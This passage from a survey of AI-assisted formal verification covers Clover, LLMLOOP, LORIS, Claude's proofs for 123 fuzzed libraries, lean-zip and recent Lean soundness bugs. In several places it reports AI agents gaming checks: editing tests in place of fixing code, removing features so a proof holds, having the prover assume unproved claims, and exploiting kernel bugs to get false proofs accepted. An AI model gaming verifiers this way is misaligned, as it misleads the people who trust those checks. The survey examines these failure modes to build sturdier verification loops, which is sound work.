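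It also does not show how the finished controllers perform, since none of Forge's checks runs them on test inputs. Verified code can still perform poorly. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that verified 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming-contest solutions in Dafny, but only 6 of the 52 passed the contest's tests after translation to Python. Another 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory.

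### Clover and LLMLOOP

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), an older system first released in 2023, looks for the kind of mistake that Forge's contracts can share with its code. It compares a function's code, a plain-English summary, and formal annotations that state the function's contract. Dafny checks the code against the annotations. In five other checks, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. For example, GPT-4 writes new annotations from the summary "returns the largest element of the array", and Dafny then tries to prove them equivalent to the old ones.

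The test set had 60 textbook programs, each with one correct version and four faulty ones. Dafny alone accepted all 240 faulty versions because their code satisfied their annotations. Clover accepted none of them. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs, or 52 when each check had ten tries. Many of the wrong rejections came from GPT-4's mistakes in Dafny syntax. *claimcheck* (2026) reuses the benchmark with 182 faulty cases, and Dafny again verifies every one.

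Clover also found real errors in another dataset. Of 33 suitable programs, it rejected nine, and six of those turned out to be wrong.

These are good results, but the programs are small, and each description has to determine exactly one output for every input. Few requirements for a robot are that precise. Clover also relies on GPT-4 to judge whether two English summaries match, and it often overlooked missing information. Extra tries make the individual checks easier to pass. When both the summary and the annotations were too weak, the check that rebuilds annotations from the summary rejected 44 of 60 programs with one try but only 30 with ten, though the other checks caught the rest.

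Clover returns compiler and verifier errors to GPT-4, but it is mainly used to choose among finished attempts. Given only the English summary, GPT-4 wrote correct code and annotations for 24 of the 60 programs on its first try. With 20 independent tries, it produced at least one correct answer for 41 programs. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of these and never accepted a wrong one. With a filter this reliable, generating new attempts can replace some of the repair.

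*LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) uses tests instead of proofs. The tool runs generated Java in a container and returns compiler errors, failed tests and warnings from static analysis, which examines code without running it, to the model. It then generates more tests and checks them by mutation, making small changes to the program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, to see whether any test fails. If none does, the tool prompts the model to improve the tests.

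LLMLOOP raised the share of 164 short problems that GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, solved in one run from 71.65% to 80.85%. More than half of that gain came from compiler errors and about a third from the example tests supplied with the problems. Static analysis added almost nothing, and the generated tests added little more than one percentage point. Some of these tests record what the program already does, so they can't show that it is wrong. When a test written by the model fails, the model may change either the program or the test, so it can remove the failure without fixing the fault.

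With LLMLOOP, the share of problems solved at least once in ten runs rose from 76.22% to 90.24%. A single run of LLMLOOP also did better than ten attempts without it. That comparison favors LLMLOOP because one run can call the model many times. The tool also starts with the model set to give nearly the same answer each time, so ten attempts without the loop add little variety.

### What a failure tells the generator

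A failed proof can be much more informative than a bare "fail", but only if the feedback loop extracts the reason for the failure. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*. Loop invariants are conditions that hold before a program loop starts and after every pass, and a prover needs them to reason about the loop without running it.

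In their example, `a` starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 on each of `m` passes, while a counter `j` runs from 1 to `m`. The goal is to prove that −m ≤ a ≤ m at the end. A model proposed three invariants:

- −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1
- j ≥ 1
- m > 0

All three are true, but they are not enough. When the loop ends, the prover can show that j > m, but not that j is exactly m + 1. If j were m + 10, `a` could be too large.

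After being told that the invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced the first one with −m ≤ a ≤ m, the statement it was supposed to prove. This does not work as an invariant because if `a` equals `m` before a loop iteration, the prover can't rule out that `a` equals `m + 1` afterwards.

Li and colleagues' tool, LORIS, prompts the model to explain its proof, translates each step into logic and checks it with an SMT solver. Here the solver rejected the step from j > m to j = m + 1. After LORIS reported this error to the model, the model added the missing invariant, j ≤ m + 1, and the proof succeeded.

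On 460 C programs, LORIS succeeded in 93.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, compared with about 85% for two competing systems that return counterexamples. But the systems differ in other ways, and LORIS produced at least four times as much output per success. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, LORIS did slightly worse than one competitor. LORIS also depends on a language model to translate the proof steps, and only 90 of the 108 translations that Li and colleagues inspected were correct.

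They did not compare LORIS with a bare failure message across the whole benchmark. *InvWeaver* (2026) comes closer by testing three recent models that were told only which invariant properties had failed. All three did substantially better when given a fuller diagnosis from the proof.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, isolated the effect of the message more cleanly. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what a dialysis machine must do in 65 situations, checked the answers with a solver, and varied only the response to a wrong answer. The model corrected 10.0% of its wrong answers after a generic rejection, 59.4% when told which requirements it had violated, and 97.1% when also given a counterexample.

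The effect may be smaller for code. If the question is whether an alarm must sound, a counterexample in which it sounds nearly gives the answer. A counterexample to a program shows where the program fails, but not how to fix it. This may be why Forge's suggested fixes are useful. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) found that, in a text-based game, pointing to the invalid command was not enough, but that also listing the valid commands worked much better than returning the raw error.

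Feedback from failing tests has shown a smaller advantage. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) gave older models one chance to repair each of 394 faulty Python programs. GPT-4o fixed 60.4% with test results and 57.5% with only the message "The code is wrong. Please fix it." Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 66.6% and 62.5%, respectively. For GPT-4o, the benefit came from tasks drawn largely from real projects. Test results made no real difference on short exercises, perhaps because the model could find the error by rereading the code. There was also no significant difference in a smaller Java experiment. Both models fixed fewer programs with linter output than with the bare message.

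Even useful feedback may be no better than starting again. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) took 290 cases that very small models had failed in eight attempts, and gave each method the same number of new attempts. Fresh attempts solved 26 cases. Showing the model its failed code reduced this to 8, and adding facts from the failed tests brought it back to 26. The failed code seems to have led the models to repeat their earlier mistakes. These models are thousands of times smaller than the largest ones, so the result may not hold for a current agent, but it shows why a repair loop should be compared with fresh attempts.

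Specific feedback can also do harm when it is wrong. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, gave models security warnings while they wrote code. One warning flagged a network setting that the task required. Although their instructions gave the task priority, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the applications unreachable. Forge's idle step was a harmless change of this kind. In a controller that can injure someone, a change made only to satisfy a verifier needs the same scrutiny as any other.

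### Nothing returns from deployment

Forge, Clover and LLMLOOP stop once they accept a program. If SRanger's distance sensor then starts reporting obstacles half a second late, the robot may hit something, but no information about the collision reaches the code generator.

The robot could log its events and mode changes, and a monitoring tool like PObserve could check them against the RoboChart model. A mismatch would reveal an error in the translation from Java, the step that Forge leaves unproved. Late sensor readings would need a separate rule, such as a limit on the time between detecting an obstacle and starting to turn, because the controller could follow its model and still react too late.

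## Turning fuzz tests into proofs: Claude and Theorem on 123 libraries

A proof needs a specification, and most existing software has none. But many open-source libraries have fuzz tests, and every fuzz test implies a simple specification, that the program must not crash, whatever bytes it receives. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company worked with Theorem, a formal-verification startup, and started from such tests to have its model Claude prove security properties of 123 libraries. These proofs apply to the compiled program itself, whereas Forge proved properties of a model extracted from Java.

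The libraries are existing open-source projects, written mostly by people, and all of them are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Claude wrote the proofs, as well as patches for the bugs it found. In a separate part of the project, Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of the Python language.

### From a test to a theorem

In a fuzz test, a short piece of code called a harness passes each generated input to the library. The harness for an XML library might call the parser on the bytes, free the memory the parser used, and exit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts each harness as an entry point, so the 123 libraries have about two apiece. The work on each one goes as follows:

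1. A compiler turns the harness and the library into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a fairly small and simple set of instructions.
2. The expected outcome of the fuzz test becomes a theorem about that program. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.
3. Claude writes a proof for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
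4. If Claude can't complete the proof, either the argument lacks a step or the program has a bug.
5. Claude patches any bug and resumes the proof on the patched program.

If b is the compiled program and run(b, x) is its execution on input x in a model of the processor and of Linux, the theorem has this form:

for every x, if |x| < 64 MB, then run(b, x) ends in a normal exit.

The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try every one. A proof covers them all by using an invariant to reason about each loop, as LORIS did for small C programs.

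An invented example shows what a blocked proof can reveal. Suppose a parser records the position of every opening bracket in a file:

```
on reading '[':
    depth = depth + 1
    start[depth - 1] = position
```

The array `start` grows as needed, and `depth` is a 24-bit counter. To prove that the last line never writes outside the array, Claude has to show that `depth` is at least 1 there. The line above adds 1 to `depth`, which guarantees this unless the counter was already at its maximum of 16,777,215. In that case, adding 1 takes it back to 0, and the parser writes to position −1, just before the start of the array.

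If another part of the parser rejects any file with brackets nested more than 1,000 deep, the code is safe and the proof only lacks that fact. Claude can prove the invariant depth ≤ 1,000 and continue the proof. If the parser has no such limit, the theorem is false, and the failed step leads to a counterexample, a file of about 17 MB that opens 16,777,216 brackets and closes none.

A fuzzer would almost certainly miss that file. Fuzzers favour short inputs because they can run more of them per second. Most also keep an input to modify further when it reaches new code, but the thousandth bracket runs the same lines as the first, so nothing guides the fuzzer towards a file with sixteen million brackets.

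### What the proofs caught

One of the real bugs was similar. It was a counter underflow, where a counter drops below zero and wraps round to a huge value. Only a rare input of about 20 MB triggers it.

The Russian technology news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and security holes. One, a buffer overflow in the widely used XML library libexpat, lets certain inputs make the program write past the end of the memory set aside for its data. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

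The project shows that a library can pass extensive fuzzing and still contain memory errors that an attacker could exploit. Its numbers don't measure how proof and fuzzing compare on new code, because OSS-Fuzz had already tested these libraries. Their maintainers had presumably fixed much of what it found, so the remaining bugs were the ones fuzzing is bad at finding.

The repair step warrants some caution because "never crashes" is a weak specification. Even a parser that rejects every file satisfies it. An agent that can edit both the program and the proof could therefore make the theorem true by removing a feature, and Rocq would accept the result. AutoCedar's fixed target prevents the model from weakening the specification, but fixing a specification this weak would not stop the agent from removing features. Running the library's ordinary tests after each patch would catch the crudest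 cases, and a maintainer should also read the patch, which is far shorter than the proof.

A proof about a patched library does not apply to the unpatched version, which users keep until the maintainers accept and release the fix. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, the specifications for those Claude could not prove, and the trusted components that were not already public. Outsiders can therefore rerun the checks on the unchanged programs and try to prove the ones Claude could not.

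Some fuzz tests support much stronger theorems, because the strength of a theorem derived from a test depends on the assertions its author wrote. A harness for a compression library can compress the input, decompress the result, and assert that it matches the original. A proof that no assertion fails then shows that compression loses nothing on any input under 64 MB, provided the program is compiled with assertions enabled.

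Claude also proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the format. The proof required a formal version of that document, which takes more work than reusing a fuzz test but establishes more about the output.

### Seven planted bugs

Claude's interpreter, which contained seven planted bugs, gave a cleaner comparison between proof and random testing. The proof caught the five bugs that random testing missed.

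Experimenters who plant bugs, rather than search for natural ones, know how many there are and can count the misses. Planting bugs also removes the head start that fuzzing had on the libraries. But with only seven bugs, five misses are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate anywhere from 29% to 96%, even if the bugs are treated as a random sample. They were not a random sample, since whoever plants a bug also decides how hard it is to trigger.

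The proof in this experiment worked differently from the proofs about the libraries. The interpreter is written in Rust, and its proof uses Verus, a verifier for Rust source code. According to OpenNET, the proof shows that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation of Python. This specification is demanding because it determines what each program should do, not just that the interpreter shouldn't crash. A planted bug that makes the interpreter print a wrong answer would break this proof but pass a check that only looks for crashes.

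To prove that an interpreter agrees with CPython, a verifier needs a formal description of Python's behaviour, not just CPython's documentation. That description may itself be wrong. For example, `-7 // 2` gives −4 in Python, which rounds down, but dividing the same integers in Rust gives −3, because Rust rounds towards zero. If the formal description also gave −3, an interpreter that used Rust's division would match it and the proof would succeed, but every Python program that relied on rounding down would get a wrong result.

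Differential testing addresses this problem. OpenNET reports that the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves about 850 programs on which the two differed. These were known edge cases, but they are still exceptions to the claim that the interpreter "follows the semantics of CPython", and someone who wanted to replace CPython with it would need a list of them.

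As in Cedar, the two checks complement each other. Random programs expose a common misunderstanding, such as one about the rounding rule, because a large share of programs that divide negative numbers will reveal it. But a fault that appears in one random program in ten million has an 84% chance of going undetected in 1.7 million tests.

### The size of the proofs

OpenNET puts the proofs about the libraries at about 180 million lines in total, and gives a figure of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions. That is some 33 lines of proof for every instruction. Cedar's proofs have between three and four lines for each line of the Lean model, although one line of Lean does far more than one machine instruction. (Another count is much higher: Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, speaks of a billion lines for the project. With 239 entry points, 600,000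 lines each would come to about 143 million, which fits the smaller total better.)

People did not need to read the 180 million lines, which would take almost six years at one line per second without a break. The approach depends on Rocq's kernel, and proof checkers can contain faults.

EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. Anthropic contrasts this with seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. The comparison makes the new proofs look somewhat more impressive than they are, because the seL4 proof established that the kernel meets its specification, a much stronger claim than that a program exits normally. Still, nobody had previously found it worthwhile to prove even the weaker claim for more than a hundred ordinary libraries, and memory errors are among the most damaging bugs in such software.

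Each release also requires more proof work, because a new version of a library compiles to different instructions and the old proof no longer applies as it stands. For a library that changes every month, the useful measures are how much of a proof survives a small change and how much work a model needs to do to repair the rest.

### Why prove the machine code?

Most of the proofs described so far concern source code or a model of it, so they rely on a compiler that may have bugs of its own. Even a correct compiler can surprise a programmer. Take this line of C, in which `n` is a signed integer and the programmer wants to detect overflow:

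```
if (n + 100 < n) return ERROR;
```

The C standard leaves the result of signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume it never happens. Under that assumption the condition is always false, and compilers often delete the line, so the safety check in the source never runs. A careful source-level verifier would report the possible overflow, but it would have to model this rule and many others like it. A proof about the compiled program deals only with the instructions the compiler produced.

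Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, makes the case for this approach on behalf of the security firm Zellic and its partner V12. Proofs about compiled code are larger, but people no longer have to trust the compiler. The model can also be simpler, since it describes a processor's instructions instead of a whole programming language. The same model works for programs from many compilers and languages, including hand-written machine code. According to OpenNET, developers also do not have to rewrite existing software in a language designed for verification.

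The approach also avoids Forge's unproved step from Java to model. The theorem is about the actual instructions in the compiled file, so no translation from source code to model can introduce an error. The proofs still assume, without proof, that the processor and operating system behave as their models do. The same two models are used for all 239 entry points, so scrutinizing them benefits every proof, but a mistake in either could undermine all of them.

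Source-level proofs still have some advantages over proofs about machine code. They are shorter, they remain valid when the compiler changes, and a programmer can trace a failed step to a line of code without working back from machine instructions. They can also cover several types of processor, whereas a machine-code proof covers only one.

### What could still fail on a server

The theorem describes a program running alone under controlled conditions. EconoTimes lists them as a RISC-V processor, modelled Linux behaviour, a single thread, a fixed memory budget, and a static binary, which contains all the library code it needs. An ordinary server departs from most of these. The bracket parser helps to show why each one matters:

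| Condition in the proof | On an ordinary server | A failure that the proof would not exclude |
|---|---|---|
| RISC-V processor | Usually x86 or ARM | The compiler produces different instructions, and one version contains an error |
| Static binary | The program loads shared libraries when it starts | A different version of a shared library behaves differently |
| One thread | Many threads may run at once | Two threads update `depth` at the same moment, and one update is lost |
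| Fixed memory | Often more memory | The modelled program runs out of memory before `depth` wraps, but the server's copy does not |
| Input under 64 MB | Whatever the application accepts | A 32-bit `depth` wraps only after 4 billion brackets, in a file of about 4 GB |
| The calls in the harness | Any function the library offers | A function that the harness never calls writes outside its array |

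The type of processor can matter even if the compiler makes no mistakes. In C, a `char` holds one byte, and the standard allows this byte to be negative on some platforms and not on others. A byte with the value 200 counts as 200 on RISC-V Linux but as −56 on x86 Linux. If a parser uses the byte directly as an index into a 256-entry table, the RISC-V program is safe, and a proof will correctly confirm it. The x86 program, built from the same source, reads memory before the start of the table.

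Anthropic acknowledges the mismatch. Leip quotes it as saying that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM and link them dynamically to glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The proofs used musl, a smaller and simpler alternative.

Zellic and V12 have begun to close this gap. In mid-September 2026 they started building a model of x86 programs in Lean, and by the end of October they had proved a security property of a complete program that uses glibc. The proof covers the program's execution from when Linux starts it, through memory allocation, input and output, to its exit. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

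Leip's figures show roughly how much harder x86 and glibc are. Before a plain C program reaches its own first function, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. During this phase, glibc uses `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. The version glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, because its developers optimised it for speed.

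This proof assumes the exact processor model of Zellic's test machine, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the process. The theorem also permits a crash during glibc's start-up, before the program's own code begins. The processor and C library are closer to those of a real server, but the proof still leaves threads and shared libraries for later and covers far fewer programs than the work on RISC-V.

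Better models of the server would not help catch a program that runs smoothly but gives the wrong answer. A parser that reads 3,000 as 300 still exits normally and satisfies the theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. It describes four ways of using language models to find them, of which the simplest worked best. When a model flags a possible logic bug, it can at least help people write down the rule that the bug would break, which a prover could then check.

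Some of the conditions in the table are easy to enforce at runtime. A server can refuse any file of 64 MB or more before it reaches the parser, and run the parser in a separate process with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. This would take a few lines of runtime checking, but the server would reject some legitimate large files. The conditions on the processor and the shared libraries are harder to enforce, because the server would have to run the exact program that Claude proved, on hardware that matches the model.

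## lean-zip: fuzzing a program that had been proved correct

For the 123 libraries, the fuzz tests came before the proofs. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, in Lean and proved it correct before anyone fuzzed it as heavily as a run in April 2026 did. That run exposed two faults, both outside the code that the proofs cover. That summer, people working with AI models also found ways to make Lean's proof checker accept false proofs.

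### What the agents proved

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude convert the C library zlib to Lean. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and got little human guidance. It first wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including the DEFLATE compression algorithm, and this version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then stated and proved theorems about the code.

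The main theorem concerns a round trip. Let C(x, l) be the result of compressing the bytes x at level l, and let D(y) be the result of decompressing y. Then:

for every x and every l, if |x| < 2³⁰, then D(C(x, l)) succeeds and returns x.

In words, any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) comes back unchanged, whatever the compression level.

De Moura calls the size limit an artifact of the proof and says a human engineer would probably have removed it. The limit has nothing to do with the zlib format. Lean requires every recursive function to finish, and one way to meet this requirement is to give the function a supply of "fuel" that shrinks with every step. The theorem then holds only for data small enough that the fuel lasts. In a version of the theorem that Lean (2026) presented in June, the caller supplies a maximum output size m, and the round trip works for all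 data up to m.

The round trip is an attractive specification because it is one line long while the code behind it is complicated, but it leaves a lot out. A compressor that returns its input unchanged would satisfy it, as would a compressor and decompressor with matching mistakes, although no other program could read their files. The zlib tests guard against matching mistakes, and the proof about the Linux kernel's zlib rules them out more directly because it uses the published format as its specification.

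The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed. In a Hacker News discussion, bumbledraven (2026), *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, the user akoboldfrying points out that a program can ask `decomp` to unpack bytes that never went through `comp`, which the theorem doesn't cover. A server that unpacks uploaded files, for example, can receive such bytes.

### The fuzzing run

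Kiran Gopinathan, who blogs as kirancodes, describes the experiment in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan gave a Claude agent a copy of lean-zip without its theorems, specifications and documentation, because the agent might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. Gopinathan also removed an optional link to the original C library so that the agent would test only the Lean code.

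The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the library that handle compression, decompression and archive files. It used the fuzzer AFL++, sanitizers for memory errors and undefined behaviour, the memory checker Valgrind, and two static analysers. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. In 105,823,818 executions, the tools found four inputs that crashed the program and one memory vulnerability. None of the memory errors was in lean-zip's own Lean code.

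Gopinathan considers this last result the remarkable one, and it is impressive for a library that reads compressed files. But it is weaker evidence for the value of the round-trip theorem than it seems. Lean is memory-safe and normally requires either a proof or a runtime check that an array index is in range, so a Lean program without a correctness proof would probably have done well too. Claude's own report credited Lean's type system. The tools also looked for crashes and memory errors, not for data that came back changed, so they could have missed a fault in the round trip itself.

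Zero failures in 105.8 million runs can't be converted directly into a failure rate for users, because a fuzzer's inputs are mostly small variations on one another. If they were independent samples of what users send, the failure rate would be below about one in 35 million, at 95% confidence. Even then, the bound wouldn't apply to an attacker, who does not send typical inputs.

### Two faults from one unchecked number

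A ZIP archive records the size of each file it contains. lean-zip's archive parser passed that number to Lean's runtime as the number of bytes to read, without checking whether the archive was that large. A 156-byte archive could therefore list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The runtime tried and failed to reserve that much memory, and the program crashed. An attacker could use such an archive for denial of service (making a program unavailable to its users). The standard `unzip` program first compares the recorded size with the actual file and rejects the archive, so a differential test against `unzip` could also have exposed the fault.

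No proof failed here, because nobody had written a theorem about the archive parser. The missing specification is easy to state. For every archive a and every entry e that the parser accepts,

start(e) + size(e) ≤ |a|,

so that each entry lies inside the archive. De Moura argues that proving something forces every assumption into the open. That can only happen in code that somebody tries to prove something about.

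The memory vulnerability was in the Lean runtime, which is written in C++ and belongs to the trusted computing base. When a Lean program allocates an array, the runtime adds a few bytes to the requested size for its own records. If the requested size is close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to a tiny number. The runtime would then reserve about 23 bytes and copy a much longer file into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory.

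In Lean's logic, the length of an array is a natural number, which cannot overflow. A proof about lean-zip can therefore be valid while the compiled program corrupts its memory. Gopinathan reports that the fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.29.1 on 14 April 2026, and also in 4.28.1, according to that version's release notes. The runtime now reports that it is out of memory, and according to the 4.29.1 notes, the developers added overflow checks everywhere else the runtime reserves memory.

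The crafted archive triggered the runtime fault through the same unchecked size, so one comparison in the parser would have protected lean-zip from both problems. Other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the runtime fault. In a verification loop, the archive parser therefore needs a new specification and a repair from the code generator, while the runtime needs a fix from its maintainers.

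### Did the proof fail?

Many readers in bumbledraven's discussion thought the title of Gopinathan's post was misleading. The user ctmnt objected that Gopinathan had found no errors in the proved code. Another, danparsonson, accepted that both faults were real but said the title suggested a flaw in the proof.

Gopinathan answered that the whole compiled program is a fair target, and argued that a user whose bitcoins are stolen through a buffer overflow would take little comfort in learning that the error was in the language runtime, especially if the seller advertised the software as formally verified. Gopinathan added that the archive parser is part of lean-zip, and that most users would say a program that crashes has a bug. Danparsonson replied that by this standard the operating system and the hardware are part of the verified system too.

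Nothing in the experiment contradicts the theorem, so the objectors are right about that, but Gopinathan is right about what a user needs to know before running the program. The post is imprecise at one point, where it describes the stripped copy as "purely the verified code" although that copy still contained the unproved parser.

Gopinathan's broader standard is safer for an automatic loop, which has to decide whether to release a program. For the 123 libraries, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input. A theorem of that kind would have been false for the archive reader, so trying to prove it could have exposed both faults. lean-zip would still need the round-trip theorem to cover its output.

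One commenter, ajaystream, proposed checking a proof's conditions at run time, as a server could check the 64 MB limit for the 123 libraries. For lean-zip, this check could reject an archive whose stated sizes don't fit before the parser allocates any memory.

### Earlier faults in verified software

John Regehr (2026) compared the result with that of fuzzing the CompCert compiler about 15 years earlier. CompCert translates C into machine code, with a proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, and compares what the compiled programs do.

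The researchers reported more than 325 bugs across the compilers they tested. Gopinathan notes that they found none in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, but some in its unverified front end, which reads the source code. After CompCert's developers fixed those, about six years of processor time spent testing the version then under development found no further cases where it generated wrong code. Other compilers had many bugs in their optimisers, which the proof had clearly helped CompCert avoid.

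Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked at three verified distributed systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network and the operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
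| Proved protocols | 0 |

lean-zip's two faults fit this pattern. It also gives testers a good idea of where to look, since a fuzzer that concentrates on the boundary of the proved code wastes less effort. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit on this principle, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

The two bugs in the verification tools are the most worrying, because a tool that wrongly reports success can make any number of bad programs look safe.

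### When the checker accepts a false proof

Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, can also have bugs. A soundness bug lets it accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof makes every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Someone who can prove 0 = 1 can also prove that a parser never crashes or that a pump never exceeds its maximum dose, even if those claims are false.

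On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a refutation of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the refutation. Three days later Gopinathan traced the error to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced the refutation to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers say they had a fix ready an hour after the report, in an account that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

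The bug involved a rare kind of data-type definition. The kernel dropped some parts of the definition before checking that they made sense. Ordinary Lean code could not exploit this, because an earlier stage of Lean checks those parts. The false proof used a metaprogram, code that runs inside Lean and can pass definitions straight to the kernel.

The fault produced none of the usual warning signs. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used it to prove 0 = 1 with kernel checking at its strictest setting, and Lean reported that the proof depended on no extra assumptions. The fault affected versions of Lean 4 before 4.32.2, which came out on 28 July, according to Lean's release notes.

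A week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof. Version 4.33.1, released 11 days later, fixed more. OpenAI's internal models had found one of these, and an OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for it. The first fix for another bug was incomplete because a second copy of the faulty check remained elsewhere in the kernel.

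Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. AI models can now find them faster. In February de Moura wrote that a proof, unlike a set of tests, "cannot be gamed". After the Collatz case, Brossard quoted him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to rely on a kernel bug. The risk is greater when a loop keeps an agent working until the kernel accepts its proof, because exploiting a bug may be easier than repairing the program. Philipp's agent took a similar but cruder shortcut when it had the prover assume what it could not prove.

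### A false proof that the kernel did not cause

Trail of Bits, a security company, found a fault in a different part of Lean while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code-review method. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of code that seem to prove the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean has a formal definition of a function that extracts part of a text, and a separate, faster compiled version. For an extremely large starting position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Proving that both answers are right gives a contradiction.

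The kernel never evaluates the compiled version. The false proof used `native_decide`, a command that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an extra assumption, or axiom. The compiler therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base. The fault affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the fix is in 4.34.0-rc1, a test release of the next version.

Unlike the Collatz proof, this one is easy to spot, because the extra axiom appears when Lean lists what the theorem depends on. A loop can reject any proof that uses an axiom outside a short permitted list.

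### What a second checker adds

Lean can export a finished proof so that a separate program can check it. Several people have written independent kernels that do this, including nanoda (in Rust) and lean4lean (in Lean). A false proof gets past two kernels only if both accept it, so the protection from using a second kernel depends on how different it is from the first.

Separating the proof from the agent's code already helps. The Lean project recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Of the five soundness bugs in Lean's notes for 4.33.0, only two could still fool comparator when used without another kernel. The table shows what would still have rejected a false proof in each of six cases:

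| Fault | Fixed in | What still rejects the false proof |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel overlooked a stray variable (Hulin) | 4.32.1 | comparator |
| The kernel dropped parts of a definition before checking them (Collatz) | 4.32.2 | An up-to-date nanoda |
| The kernel's answer depended on the order of earlier comparisons | 4.33.1 | nanoda |
| The kernel misjudged whether a term was a proposition | 4.33.1 | Probably lean4lean, but not the nanoda of the time |
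| A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | 4.33.1 | nanoda |
| A compiled function disagreed with its definition (Trail of Bits) | 4.34.0-rc1 | A check of the axioms |

The Collatz proof also got past nanoda, but only in a version that was a week out of date. That version had a different bug, and the proof exploited both. The nanoda bug had become public just before. Kumar thought this was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Brossard concludes that independent checking was not sufficient in this case. Lean's developers conclude that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two unrelated bugs. Both are right. The second kernel makes a false proof harder to find but does not rule it out, because a model that can search for one bug can also search for two.

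Shared code weakens the protection. lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel in the Collatz case because that part of its code was ported from the official kernel. Separate code does not always help, though. In the fourth case in the table, the independent implementation nanoda accepted the same false proof as the official kernel.

In the fifth case, lean-zip's memory fault also affected Lean's official kernel, which uses the same runtime as compiled Lean programs. According to Lean's notes for 4.33.1, the overflowing counter could make the kernel use memory that the runtime had already released, and an attacker with enough memory available could use this to get a proof of a contradiction accepted. nanoda wasn't affected because it doesn't use that runtime. A runtime fault can therefore harm a verified program in two ways, by corrupting its memory when it runs and by causing the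 kernel to accept a false proof about it.

Brossard recommends rechecking old proofs with a repaired kernel. A loop can do this automatically if it stores each proof with the program it supports. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, four releases each fixed a soundness bug, so the loop would have had to recheck its proofs four times.

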